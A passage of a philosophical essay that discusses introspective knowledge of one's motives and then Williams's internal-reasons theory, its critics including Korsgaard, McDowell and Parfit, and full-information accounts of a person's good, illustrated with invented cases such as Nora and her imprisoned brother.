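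Choice blindness raises a further difficulty, as Hubacher Haerle recognises. A feature that only the second face has can't have been even one of several causes of choosing the first. He replies that nobody secretly swaps our choices in everyday life, so the results may not generalise. That's fair, but the sceptic worries that we might invent our explanations in the same way when nobody has tricked us. One finding suggests that we don't always do so. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina. Participants were less confident about the altered answers than about the others, even when they hadn't noticed the change. So defending an opinion one never gave may not feel the same as defending one's own.

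Hubacher Haerle's account has a more serious weakness, which is that it may make knowing one's motives too easy. If Jane's worry about Emma contributed even slightly to her opening the letter, she could count as knowing one of her motives without knowing that she acted mainly out of curiosity. He considers requiring that the motive one identifies be a relevant cause, but he isn't convinced that this is necessary. It surely is necessary for many purposes, such as when Emma asks why Jane read her letter and isn't asking about a minor contributing factor.

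### From stockings to careers

None of these experiments studied a decision that someone had thought about for weeks, such as whether to change career. A person who has made such a decision has usually gone over her reasons many times, and perhaps discussed them with friends, so she doesn't have to come up with an explanation on the spot. Hubacher Haerle suggests that therapy, keeping a diary and talking to friends are likely to be more reliable than a moment's introspection. Petitmengin's interviews give this some support.

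There is also some evidence that people are harder to fool about what matters to them. In the moral survey, the more strongly participants agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice that somebody had reversed it. Even when they had chosen the most extreme rating, though, they missed 31% of the reversals. Participants who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

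Important decisions may also give people more reason to deceive themselves. People's self-respect doesn't depend on why they prefer one imaginary flat to another, so we can learn little from Morris and colleagues' results about Jane, who would rather not think of herself as nosy. Thinking for longer may not help her if she spends the time finding better arguments for opening the letter.

Even a good experiment on considered decisions would, like the stocking study, show an effect on a group without showing which individuals were affected. In the case of the employer who chooses candidate A over the equally skilled candidate B, researchers could send matched applications to hundreds of employers and show that, as a group, they favour people like A. Most of the employers might sincerely deny any bias, and some of them would be wrong. But a few would have chosen A without any bias, and this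 employer couldn't learn from the experiment whether he was one of them.

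## Do an agent's reasons change when her false beliefs are corrected?

Nisbett and Wilson asked why people chose the stockings they did, not which pair they had reason to choose. A person can be wrong about what she has reason to do even if she knows her own motives perfectly. Bernie, the man with the petrol, knows why he is about to drink. He wants a gin and tonic and thinks he is holding one. But he is wrong about whether he has a reason to drink it. If somebody tells him about the petrol, does he lose a reason or learn that he never had one?

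Most recent discussion of this question starts from Williams's *Internal and external reasons*. Williams thought that Bernie never had a reason, and he built a general theory around this verdict. On this theory, a person's reasons depend on what she cares about, but not on her mistakes.

### Williams's four propositions

The simplest theory of this kind says that a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it will satisfy one of her desires. Philosophers sometimes attribute this theory to Hume, but Williams thought Hume's views were more complex and called the theory the "sub-Humean model". He started from this model and revised it, arriving at four propositions about internal reason statements, which are claims about someone's reasons that are true only if she has a suitable motive.

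The first proposition is that an internal reason statement is false if the agent's motivational set contains nothing suitable. For Williams, this set can include loyalties, long-term projects, patterns of emotional reaction and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, as well as ordinary desires, and none of these has to be selfish.

The second proposition deals with false beliefs. Williams thought that Bernie, who mistakes petrol for gin, has no reason to drink it. One consideration on the other side is that if Bernie drinks, we can explain it by citing what he wanted and believed, just as we would if the drink were really gin. But Williams thought that internal reasons have to do with an agent's rationality as well as with explaining his behaviour. When we correctly say that someone has a reason, we say something that he could also conclude by deliberating, and Bernie couldn't correctly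 conclude that he has a reason to drink petrol.

So a desire gives no reason to act if the agent has it only because of a false belief, or if she is wrong to think that the action would help to satisfy it. The example fits either description, depending on which desire we consider. Bernie's desire to drink this stuff depends on a false belief. His desire for gin doesn't, but drinking this stuff won't satisfy it.

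It follows, as the third proposition states, that people can be wrong about their own reasons, as Bernie is, or ignorant of them, as Ronnie is when he hasn't heard about the dancing. Williams held that an unknown fact gives someone a reason only if its relevance is "fairly close and immediate". This condition makes little difference to Ronnie, who only needs to hear about one party, but it matters more when a large part of someone's life rests on a mistake.

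The fourth proposition is that people can discover their internal reasons by deliberating. Williams thought deliberation included more than finding means to ends. Someone may also work out which way of getting what she wants is cheapest or most pleasant, arrange two activities so that she has time for both, judge which of two conflicting aims matters more to her, or decide what would make an entertaining evening. She may imagine an outcome so vividly that she stops wanting it, or starts wanting something new. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, explains that deliberation is sound, in Williams's sense, when the agent reasons validly, makes full use of her imagination and starts from true beliefs. The reasons she discovers need not be decisive, since she may have stronger reasons to do something else.

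### A life's work built on a mistake

Suppose Nora's brother Tom went to prison fifteen years ago for starting a fire that killed a nightwatchman. Nora is convinced he is innocent. She gave up her job to campaign for his release, she spends her savings on lawyers, and she met most of her friends through the campaign. But Tom did start the fire. Nora's mistake is deep, because if she learned the truth, she could no longer say she was trying to free an innocent man.

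Williams's second proposition settles part of Nora's case. She wants to prove that Tom is innocent only because she falsely believes that he is, so this desire gives her no reason to pay the lawyers. If she learns the truth, she will discover that she has lacked this reason for fifteen years, rather than lose it at that point. She was still acting rationally relative to what she believed.

The rule needs some care, though, because a desire can depend on a false belief in two ways. The belief may have given rise to the desire, or it may be what sustains it. Suppose that while working on Tom's case, Nora read about other people whom courts had convicted on bad forensic evidence, and came to care about them too. She would never have heard of them if she hadn't been wrong about Tom, but she would go on caring about them if she found out that he was guilty. It would be absurd to say that this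 concern gives her no reason to help them because of how she acquired it. So the rule should apply only to desires that a false belief sustains. (It isn't enough to ask which desires she would lose if she found out, because the shock might destroy some that had nothing to do with Tom's guilt.)

Without her belief in Tom's innocence, Nora can still deliberate from her other concerns and abilities. She loves her brother, hates to see courts convict innocent people, likes her friends in the campaign, and has become good at reading trial transcripts. She might conclude that she has reason to visit Tom, to take up another prisoner's case, or to look for a job before her money runs out. She might have to ask what loyalty to a guilty brother would consist in, which is a harder question of the same kind as what would make for an entertaining evening. She may even have had a reason to pay the lawyers,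 though not the one she would have given. She had such a reason if she wanted Tom out of prison whether or not he started the fire, and the lawyers had some chance of getting him out on a technicality.

It is less clear which of these reasons Nora already has while she still believes in Tom, and here the proviso matters. As Williams suggested, we can ask what her ignorance explains. Her ignorance of Tom's guilt directly explains why she is spending her savings on proving his innocence, so it is natural to say she has a reason to stop. But suppose that if she learned the truth, she would spend two miserable years doing very little and then, after a chance conversation, train as a nurse. It sounds wrong to say she already has a reason to train as a nurse, because her mistake about Tom doesn't closely or immediately explain why she isn't one. So when a mistake is deep, with Williams's theory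 we may be able to say fairly definitely which reasons the person lacks, but only vaguely which reasons she has instead.

If all of Nora's motives depended on Tom's innocence, she would have nothing to deliberate from, and Williams would have to say that she had no reason to do anything. It is hard to imagine a real person like this, because people get hungry and tired whatever they find out. But we can imagine Nora becoming so bitter that she stops caring about her health. Williams discussed a similar person, who needs medicine but has no interest in staying healthy. Williams thought that when we say such a person has a reason to take the medicine, we often suspect that at some level he must want to be well. If we still say he has a reason when we are sure that he doesn't want to be well and couldn't come to want it by sound deliberation, we mean an external reason.

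### Owen Wingrave

Williams's main example of a claim about external reasons comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him by sound deliberation to enlist. Even if his family knew this, they would still say there is a reason for him to enlist. Williams argued that such claims are false, incoherent, or misleading ways of saying something else.

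Williams starts from the idea that if something is a reason for action, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did. But the fact that Owen has an external reason to enlist couldn't by itself explain his enlisting, because it is supposed to hold even when he has no inclination to enlist. The explanation also needs something about Owen's psychology, such as his coming to believe that the family tradition is a reason for him. Williams allowed that this belief could motivate Owen. But a man who believes that family honour gives him reasons is already disposed to act on it, so by then he has an internal reason. To understand external reasons, we have to ask what Owen would be coming to believe, and how he could be right.

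Owen's family might win him over with stirring speeches, but this wouldn't be enough to show that he had an external reason to enlist. He would also have to become motivated because he came to believe that he had the reason, and come to believe it because he was thinking about the matter in the right way. Williams took this to imply that if Owen had an external reason, deliberating rationally would motivate him to enlist, whatever motives he started with. Williams didn't see how this could be true, since Owen has no motive from which he could reach a motive to enlist by deliberating. If he did, he would have had an internal reason to enlist all along.

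### Two readings of the argument

According to Finlay, most commentators think that the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist only if it can motivate him to enlist.
2. It can motivate him only if something in his motivational set could make it do so.
3. If it is an external reason, nothing in his motivational set could make it do so.
4. So it isn't an external reason.

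This argument is weak because "can" is ambiguous. It may mean that the tradition would motivate Owen if he were ideally rational. Many philosophers regard the first premise, read this way, as a platitude, but the second becomes doubtful, because people may be less than ideally rational in lacking some motive. Few of us would say this about Owen's dislike of the army, but many would say it about a man indifferent to other people's suffering. Alternatively, "can" may mean that the tradition would motivate Owen if he deliberated soundly from the motives he has. The second premise is then more plausible, but the first rules out any reason that such deliberation couldn't lead the agent to act on, and externalists believe in such reasons.

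It is also unclear what belongs in a motivational set. If it contains only desires and similar states, the second premise assumes that beliefs can't produce a new motive unless the agent already has a suitable desire. As Jay Wallace pointed out, this is a causal claim, so it is hard to see how Williams could know it without evidence. If the set also contains every disposition to be moved by something, the second premise is trivially true. But then an external reason must be one that the agent has no disposition to act on, and few externalists think their case depends on such reasons.

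Finlay doubts that Williams meant any of this, partly because Williams explicitly allowed that a belief might motivate someone by itself. Finlay reads the argument as starting from a claim about what "reason" means. Davidson had treated the reasons that justify an action as one kind of explanation of it. This can't be quite right, because we can explain why Bernie drinks although nothing justifies it, and Ronnie has a reason to go to a party that he isn't going to, so there is no action to explain. Finlay thinks Williams tried to solve the problem by setting aside error and ignorance. On this view, the gin in a glass is a reason for someone to drink from it if the gin explains why he would be motivated to drink if he deliberated soundly.

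If this is what "reason" means, external reasons are hard to defend. Owen's family would be claiming that the tradition explains why he would be motivated to enlist if he deliberated soundly, regardless of his actual desires and dispositions. But nothing explains what a person would be motivated to do regardless of his desires and dispositions.

An externalist might reply that a rational person is disposed to do whatever he believes he has reason to do. If Owen has this disposition, believing that the tradition is a reason would motivate him to enlist, but it wouldn't make the belief true. If he had decided that the number of windows in the barracks was a reason to enlist, that would have motivated him too. Finlay compares the externalist's reply to Baron Münchhausen's claim to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

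This version of the argument is better than the standard one because it doesn't assume that only desires can motivate or that rationality never requires any particular concern. It is also more modest, since Williams could accept that Owen had a reason to enlist if Owen had even a dormant disposition to respond to the family tradition. But the argument relies heavily on the claim about meaning, which Finlay thinks is probably its weakest point. Even if a reason is a kind of explanation, it may explain why an action would be good rather than why somebody would do it. When a friend says that the thin ice is a reason not to cross a pond, she seems to be telling you what is wrong with crossing it, not how you would feel about it after careful thought.

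### Could reason itself supply the motive?

Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, argued that facts about motivation can't show that reason is unable to guide us. Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, explains that she distinguishes content scepticism, the view that reason by itself gives us no substantive guidance about what to do, from motivational scepticism, which is doubt about whether reason can move us to act. Hume and Williams seem to use motivational scepticism to show that morality can't rest on reason alone. Korsgaard replies that motivational scepticism has no force unless we already accept content scepticism.

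Suppose that reason required people to give some weight to the interests of others. Those interests could then move any fully rational person. If a man was completely unmoved by them, we would conclude that he wasn't fully rational, not that the requirement didn't exist. Most of us would conclude the same about the rationality of a man who wants to recover, knows that a pill will cure him, and still has no inclination to take it. So a selfish man's indifference to others isn't enough to show that he has no reason to help them. We would also have to show that reason doesn't require him to care.

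Finlay reports that Williams claimed to have no basic disagreement with Korsgaard on this point. If everybody has a capacity for practical reason, and exercising it properly would lead anyone to care about others, then everybody has an internal reason to help others. Williams even thought that Kant believed only in internal reasons. Williams and Korsgaard still disagree about whether reason makes any such demands.

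Korsgaard's argument seems correct, but it doesn't show that there are reasons everyone shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a person is rational only if general principles consistently motivate them, and that these principles make up the person's conception of their practical identity. But the Wingraves could say the same of their principles of family honour. To show that a selfish man has a reason to help others, Korsgaard needs principles that he can't reject without being irrational.

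### Coming to see a reason

In *Might there be external reasons?* (2012, first published in 1995), John McDowell questions a different part of the argument, Williams's assumption that if Owen comes to accept a reason by thinking about the matter in the right way, he must have deliberated correctly. McDowell objects that someone may come to see a reason through a change more like a conversion, without having deliberated from his earlier motives.

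Suppose a man finds his elderly father's phone calls a nuisance, and no amount of deliberation would persuade him to ring more often. Then he spends a month in hospital, and afterwards his father's loneliness strikes him as an obvious reason to ring. He didn't infer this from anything he cared about before. He would say that his father's loneliness had been a reason all along and he had failed to see it, not that it became a reason when he left hospital.

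But people can also be converted for the worse. Suppose the speeches convert Owen, and he says that he had never seen the point of family honour before. We can't distinguish him from the son by how obvious their new reasons seem to them. A defender of McDowell can say that the son has come to see a genuine reason, while Owen only thinks he has. This reply isn't unreasonable, but it assumes that some external reasons exist. So the appeal to conversion shows how people might discover external reasons if there are any, without showing that there are.

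Williams replied that a claim about someone's reasons should be specifically about that person, and not just apply a general standard to him. On his view, if "he has a reason to ring his father" means only that a good son would ring, the claim is about good sons in general rather than this one. This reply is inadequate as it stands, because the lonely man is this son's father and nobody else's. The claim is therefore about this son in particular, even if it isn't about what he wants.

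In 1979, Williams suggested that people who talk about external reasons are accusing others of being irrational, and that this accusation is "bluff". He accepted that we can call someone cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, or say that things would be better if that person changed. He later agreed with McDowell that it had been a mistake to single out the word "irrational". This concession makes externalism easier to defend, because an externalist can now say that the son was blind to a reason without accusing him of having reasoned badly.

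Williams's own position also contains a tension. He thought that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration and conversion, and he considered this vagueness a virtue of his theory. If the son's month in hospital can count as part of deliberating, he had an internal reason to ring his father all along. But if deliberation is that broad, it is hard to find a reason that anyone definitely lacks. If we define it more strictly, we need to explain why vividly imagining being old and lonely would have counted as deliberating, but feeling what it was like through illness did not.

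### Agony on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, agrees with Williams about cases like Bernie's. He imagines a hotel guest who wrongly thinks that the building is burning. It may be rational for the guest to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. If the canal is frozen and he hasn't noticed, he even has a reason, unknown to him, to stay where he is. But Parfit thinks that reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving, never from desires. We usually have reason to satisfy our desires only because we usually want things worth having. On this view, Ronnie has a reason to go to the party because he would enjoy the dancing, not because he wants to dance.

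In an interview, Parfit (1995) describes an imaginary man with "Future Tuesday Indifference". The man cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose great agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday or Wednesday. He need not have made any factual mistake, since we can suppose he knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday and that he will be the one to feel it. According to Parfit, the fact that the agony will be much worse is a reason for him not to prefer it.

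T. R. Edward sets out a simpler version of this argument, which Parfit used in *On What Matters* (2011). It concerns someone who doesn't care about future agony on any day. She has a reason to avoid that agony. But if people have reason only to satisfy their present desires, she has no such reason. So that view of reasons is false.

An internalist can reply that nobody who deliberated soundly would be indifferent to future agony, because sound deliberation involves imagining what the agony would be like. This is probably true of human beings, but it doesn't seem to be a necessary truth. If someone did remain indifferent, Williams would have to say that she had no reason to avoid agony. Parfit's imaginary man will desperately want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, but on Williams's theory that future desire gives him a reason now only if it is suitably connected with something he cares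 about now.

Williams could accept this conclusion. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Internal and external reasons*, he thought that someone has a reason to consider the distant future as important as the near future only if she happens to have a prudent psychology. He could still call the man who is indifferent to Tuesdays imprudent. He could also warn us not to rely on our judgments about somebody so strange. When we say that this man has a reason to avoid the agony, we may be unable to stop thinking that he must really mind it, as with the person who needs medicine.

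This may explain part of our reaction, but probably not all of it. Philosophers who think that reasons depend on desires have often accepted that a thoroughly selfish person might have no reason to act morally. It is harder to accept that someone might have no reason to avoid agony, even when we remember that he doesn't care about it. Parfit's example therefore supports external reasons much better than Owen's does, since most of us side with Owen against his family.

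But the example supports only part of Parfit's view. In *Reasons and Motivation*, Parfit (1997) claims that all reasons are external, whereas the agony case shows at most that some are. He also thinks we never have a reason to do something just because it would satisfy a desire. The New York Review of Books reports his example of a person who wants to be in agony. Surely this desire gives him no reason to put his hand in a fire. We can agree and still think that other desires give us reasons. If I would be equally happy with a blue door or a green one, but I want a blue one, this seems to be some reason to buy blue paint.

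### Can a motive be mistaken?

Williams and Parfit agree that a false factual belief can make it rational to do something we have no reason to do, and that we can have reasons we don't know about. They can also agree that correcting a false belief may remove a motive. For example, once Nora learns the truth about Tom, she will presumably stop wanting to prove that he is innocent.

Parfit and Williams disagree about motives that don't rest on any false belief. Parfit thinks our most important practical reasons include reasons for wanting things, which desire-based theories can't recognise or explain. On his view, the man who doesn't care about Tuesdays has a reason to care, but fails to respond to it. Williams thinks the man's indifference is a mistake only if he could correct it by deliberating from what he already cares about. Some philosophers hope for a compromise on which fully informed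 people would all end up with the same desires, so correcting everyone's beliefs would also correct their motives.

Williams needs to explain why we should set aside an agent's false beliefs, but not her cruelty or indifference, when we ask what her reasons are. In later work that Finlay discusses, Williams answered that anyone who deliberates has a general interest in getting the facts and the reasoning right. So when we tell Bernie that his glass contains petrol, we are appealing to something he already cares about, whereas we can't assume that everybody cares about being kind.

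But people don't always want to know the truth, as Williams admitted. Nora may be afraid to look at the evidence against Tom, because the campaign is all she has. Even so, her belief that he is innocent doesn't give her a reason to pay lawyers to prove it. An externalist could argue that this is because of the facts about Tom, whether or not Nora has any interest in them. An internalist could reply that what Nora wants already makes the facts relevant. She wants to free an innocent man, not just to feel that she is doing so, and she can't free an innocent man by freeing Tom if he is guilty. This reply seems right, but it doesn't apply to a person who knows the facts and doesn't care about them.

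Externalists also point out that reasons for belief don't seem to depend on desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a husband who believes, against all the evidence, that his wife is faithful because he wants it to be true. The evidence is a reason for him to change his mind, whatever he wants. If there are external reasons for belief, it may seem arbitrary to deny that there are external reasons for action. An internalist can answer that beliefs by their nature aim at truth, whereas actions aim at satisfying the agent's desires. But Parfit would deny that this is all our actions should aim at. Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* examines several newer arguments for internalism, including some that appeal to an analogy between reasons for belief and reasons for action, and concludes that none gives us sufficient reason to accept internalism.

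Internalists can still criticise people for bad motives. Williams discussed a man who isn't nice to his wife and claims to see no reason to be nicer. Even if the man really has no such reason, we can call him ungrateful, selfish and nasty, and we can blame him. Williams thought that if the man wants other people's respect, blame may give him a new reason. Critics object that we should blame people because they deserve it, not because it works. It is also hard to believe, as Williams's account implies, that his wife's unhappiness may give the man no reason to treat her better until somebody blames him or could be expected to.

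If Nora stops caring about her health, her friends will probably still tell her that she has a reason to see a doctor. If they are internalists, they must mean that something she still cares about would lead her to go if she thought it through, whereas externalists can mean it even if nothing would. But her friends may not need to choose between the two views because, as Williams said of the person who needs medicine, we can seldom be sure that nothing she cares about would lead her to go.

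## What would an agent want if she knew everything relevant?

Williams counted only those unknown facts that bear fairly closely on what a person is doing, so it sounded wrong to say that Nora already has a reason to train as a nurse. Other philosophers have dropped this restriction. They would imagine a Nora who knows everything relevant to her future, including what each life open to her would be like, and ask what she would want. On their view, if this informed Nora would want to be a nurse, the real Nora has a reason to become one, even if she would need years to find that out.

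A full-information account holds that a person's good, or her reasons, are determined by what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, credits Henry Sidgwick with perhaps the first explicit version. In Sidgwick's version, a man's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of everything he could do.

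Two examples in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) show why removing false beliefs might not be enough. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not realising that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She only needs her mistake corrected. But a person who would love pineapple may have no desire to try it because she doesn't know what it tastes like, and she needn't believe anything false about it. If eating it would be good for her, a theory based on her desires has to use the desires she would have with more information, not just those she would have without false beliefs.

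Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds two attractive ideas behind such theories. One is that a person's good depends on something in herself, and the other is that she is in a better position to judge it when she knows more. Applied to reasons, the theories have a common form:

> A has reason to do X in circumstances C if and only if A's idealised self would want A to do X in C.

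They differ over what the idealised self must be like.

### Brandt, Railton and Smith

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly calls to mind all the relevant information available, as vividly as possible and at the times when it could affect what she wants. Nobody praises her, threatens her or tells her what to value. A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive this treatment or arise from it.

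Suppose that a dog bit Martin when he was four, and he has disliked all dogs ever since. He knows that most dogs are harmless, so his dislike doesn't depend on a false belief about that. Brandt thought that dwelling on such facts could weaken an aversion, much as repeated harmless encounters might. He would call Martin's aversion irrational if it would disappear this way, and would not object to it otherwise.

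Brandt limited available information to what the science of the person's own day and other accessible evidence support. Loeb objects that this makes what is good for people depend implausibly on when they live. For example, before anyone had evidence that smoking causes cancer, cognitive psychotherapy couldn't have used that fact to show a smoker that he would be better off stopping.

Peter Railton's informed self has no such limit. In "Moral Realism" (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and will make him feel worse, whereas clear fluids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want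 clear fluids, so these are in Lonnie's interest. (Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual one, not what he would want to drink himself.)

Lonnie's case requires much less knowledge than the theory supplies. A doctor who told him a few facts about dehydration would be as useful to him as Lonnie-Plus. The demand for complete knowledge makes much difference only when someone has to choose a career or a way of life.

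In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that our reasons depend on what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and her desires are as coherent and unified as she can make them. Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, points out that Smith adds the coherence requirement to Williams's account but drops the requirement to imagine things vividly. Stephen Darwall requires vivid awareness of everything relevant, while David Lewis requires only perfect powers of imagination. These differences can affect what reasons someone has. A man might remain unmoved by a vivid picture of his neighbour's poverty, yet come to care about it when he tried to reconcile his indifference with his concern for his own family. He would then have a reason to help on Smith's theory, but perhaps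 not on Williams's.

### Would everyone end up wanting the same things?

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Smith was also optimistic that all people who had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires would end up with the same desires, whatever they had wanted at first. Brandt and Railton did not need this claim. If Smith is right, the fact that a cruel man has never cared about kindness does not show that he has no reason to be kind.

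To support the claim that people would converge, Smith pointed to disputes that moral argument has helped to settle, such as the one over slavery. Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's theory of reasons but denies that people would converge, because what they would end up wanting depends on what they wanted at the start.

To illustrate Joyce's denial, suppose one man cares only about completing his stamp collection, and his neighbour cares only about relieving suffering. Each knows all the facts, and neither has conflicting desires. To argue that their desires would converge, Smith would have to show that the collector's are less coherent than they look, and it is hard to see how he could without assuming that a coherent person cares about strangers. Agreement about slavery doesn't help Smith much, because many of the people who changed their minds already cared about others to some extent.

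Convergence would also need an explanation. According to Sobel, Smith thinks the best one would be that there are very unobvious moral truths that people can discover by reasoning. But then these truths would seem to give people their reasons, and their informed desires would only be a sign of them. Something similar may be true of Lonnie. Railton wrote that his account tracks a person's good, and it is natural to say that Lonnie should drink clear fluids because he is dehydrated, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to.

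### Can one person know what every life is like?

In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), Sobel argued that nobody could have the knowledge that informed-desire theories require, though he now defends such theories. Suppose Nora could become a nurse or join a silent religious order. A written description wouldn't tell her what twenty years of silence are like, so her informed self would apparently have to experience both lives and every other life open to her.

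If she lives these lives one after another and remembers each, the earlier ones will change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. Someone who has already kissed many people can't find out what a new kiss would have been like as her first. Similarly, a woman who remembers forty years on a hospital ward can't learn what life in the convent would be like without those memories.

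We could instead imagine that Nora forgets each life before she begins the next and gets all the memories back at the end. Gwern's outline of the argument, *Against utilitarianism*, calls this the "amnesia" version, as opposed to the "serial" one. But in this version Nora may judge the lives differently at different times. As a nun she thinks the ward was full of pointless bustle, and as a nurse she thinks the convent is a waste of a life. When her memories return, she can consider both opinions, but she is no longer the nun or the nurse, and it isn't obvious why her new opinion should overrule theirs.

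Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a related objection to the idea that we could choose well if we could survey all our possible lives at once. How a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. A timid woman who imagines being a war reporter with her timidity intact learns only what that life would be like for a timid person. If her informed self becomes bold in order to appreciate it, she must become timid again to appreciate a quiet life, and she can't be both when she compares them. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, contrasts this with choosing an ice cream, since someone can taste two flavours without becoming a different person. The ideal adviser would need to change character to suit each life, though Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved such an adviser impossible.

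Perhaps the adviser doesn't need to be perfect. Gwern mentions Stephen Campbell's proposal that she compare lives in pairs to produce a ranking that is accurate but not precise. Anton Tupa denies that she must adopt the viewpoint of the person living a life to judge it. One could also accept that some lives are incomparable, so that neither nursing nor the convent would be better for Nora. These replies make the theory more believable, but they also reduce what we can expect from it. If Nora's informed self would have no settled preference between two careers, the formula won't tell Nora which to choose, even though complete information seemed to promise more than the correction of a few errors in decisions like this.

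The aim of full information may also be flawed. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's suggestion that the limitations full information removes are fundamental in shaping our capacity to value things. Nora might come to love nursing partly because it was her only working life, and a woman who remembered a thousand others may be unable to love it for that reason.

### The same facts, presented differently

David Velleman objected in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988) that information affects our desires partly through how it is presented. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to have a knee replacement. One film shows a surgeon sawing through bone, and another shows former patients walking in the hills. Both are accurate and vivid, but after the first she wants to cancel the operation, and after the second she wants to have it next week.

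If we show Ruth both films, we still have to decide which comes last, how close the camera gets to the saw, and how often she watches each. Even without films, one description of the operation may put her off more than another that conveys the same facts. So there may be no single thing that Ruth would want if she were fully informed.

Brandt could reply that a rational person wouldn't let the camera angle influence her. That is surely true, but it assumes some standard for how much each fact ought to influence her. Brandt had hoped to avoid needing such a standard by exposing people to the facts and letting the effect on their desires determine which desires were rational.

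### Why should the actual person listen?

Even if we could describe a single informed Nora with definite desires, the actual Nora might not care what the informed Nora wanted. Suppose that, after all those lives, the informed Nora finds loyalty to one brother parochial and wants the actual Nora to forget about Tom. The actual Nora can accept that the informed Nora knows far more and still ask why she should defer to her.

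Rosati therefore thinks that the conditions for idealising a person must themselves matter to that person. According to "two-tier internalism", a later proposal that Sobel discusses, something is good for Nora only if she would care about it under suitable conditions. Those conditions are suitable only if, when thinking as clearly as people ordinarily can, she would care about what she would want under them. Nursing could be good for her even if she doesn't already want to be a nurse. But if she would reasonably not care that a version of herself who had lived a thousand lives favoured nursing, that version's desires don't settle what is good for her.

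Rosati also complains that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motivations, even though her ideals may conflict with them. Nora might be bitter and wish she weren't. Beaulieu (1997) answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals are part of a person's motivations. This is a good answer for Nora's existing ideals, but it doesn't explain why she should defer to a self whose ideals come from lives she will never lead.

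Sobel thinks the worry about alien advisers is easy to exaggerate. When we visit an unfamiliar town, we ask people who live there which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse their advice because knowing what they know might change our tastes. But he says we ask people we expect to be relevantly similar to us. I would trust a local who shares my tastes over a food critic whose wide experience has given them very different ones. The more experience the informed Nora has, the more her tastes may likewise differ from the actual Nora's.

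### Why correct desires at all?

David Enoch's challenge in "Why Idealize?" (2005) would remain even if all these difficulties were solved. If a person's reasons come from her desires, why should we use corrected desires instead of the ones she has?

Enoch compares idealisation to checking that your watch works before you read the time. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a watch with a flat battery would be as accurate as any other. Asking what someone would want if she were better informed makes sense if her desires help us find out what is worth pursuing, but apparently not if they determine it.

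A defender might say that without the correction, Lonnie would have reason to drink milk and Bernie to drink petrol. Enoch agrees that these results are unacceptable, but he thinks a theory needs more in its favour than giving the right answers. Otherwise its defenders are just adjusting it until it matches what they already believed about people's reasons. He adds that the usual motives for basing reasons on desires favour actual desires. Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do, and Railton thought that a person's good must engage her. Both were talking about actual people.

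We tend to trust our desires more when we know what we are choosing, and Lewis took this as support for idealising. Enoch replies that ordinary people want more information because they assume that some things are worth having whether or not anyone wants them. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary thinking about value. This exception is large because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Railton and Williams all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

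Sobel's main reply is that there are independent facts for the informed agent to get right, but they are about what her options would be like, not about which option is best. To find out which ice cream someone likes most, we might have her rinse her mouth between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them. These steps are meant to ensure that she responds to the ice cream itself and not to a lingering taste or the order of the samples. We can design them without any idea of which flavour she ought to prefer.

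This explains why somebody who cares only about desires should care about information. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a happy marriage that isn't on offer. In one sense she does want to marry him, but as Sobel puts it, her desire isn't for the option as it really is. Sobel also denies that only our actual desires connect us with our good. I needn't feel alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because I haven't yet discovered that I would like it. Williams certainly thought people could fail to be moved by their reasons, which would be impossible if having a reason required actually being motivated by it, as Enoch's reading of Williams suggests. And an informed agent's desires are so hard to discover that someone who wanted to rig a theory wouldn't choose her.

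This seems a good answer to the charge that idealisation is arbitrary, but it works better for discarding desires than for adding them. We can object to the woman's desire to marry because it is directed at something that doesn't exist. A person who has never thought about pineapple has no misdirected desire to correct. Sobel can say that only her response to the real taste would be about pineapple at all. But that response still isn't a desire she has, and someone who thinks that only her actual concerns can give her reasons may want to know why it counts. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

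Donald Hubin appeals to a person's actual desires, not imaginary ones. On his view, what counts is whether something satisfies her desires for things she wants for their own sake, and information merely shows her how to satisfy them. If she is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, this is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch replies that Hubin, too, must explain why these desires count and others don't.

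### Correcting a single mistake

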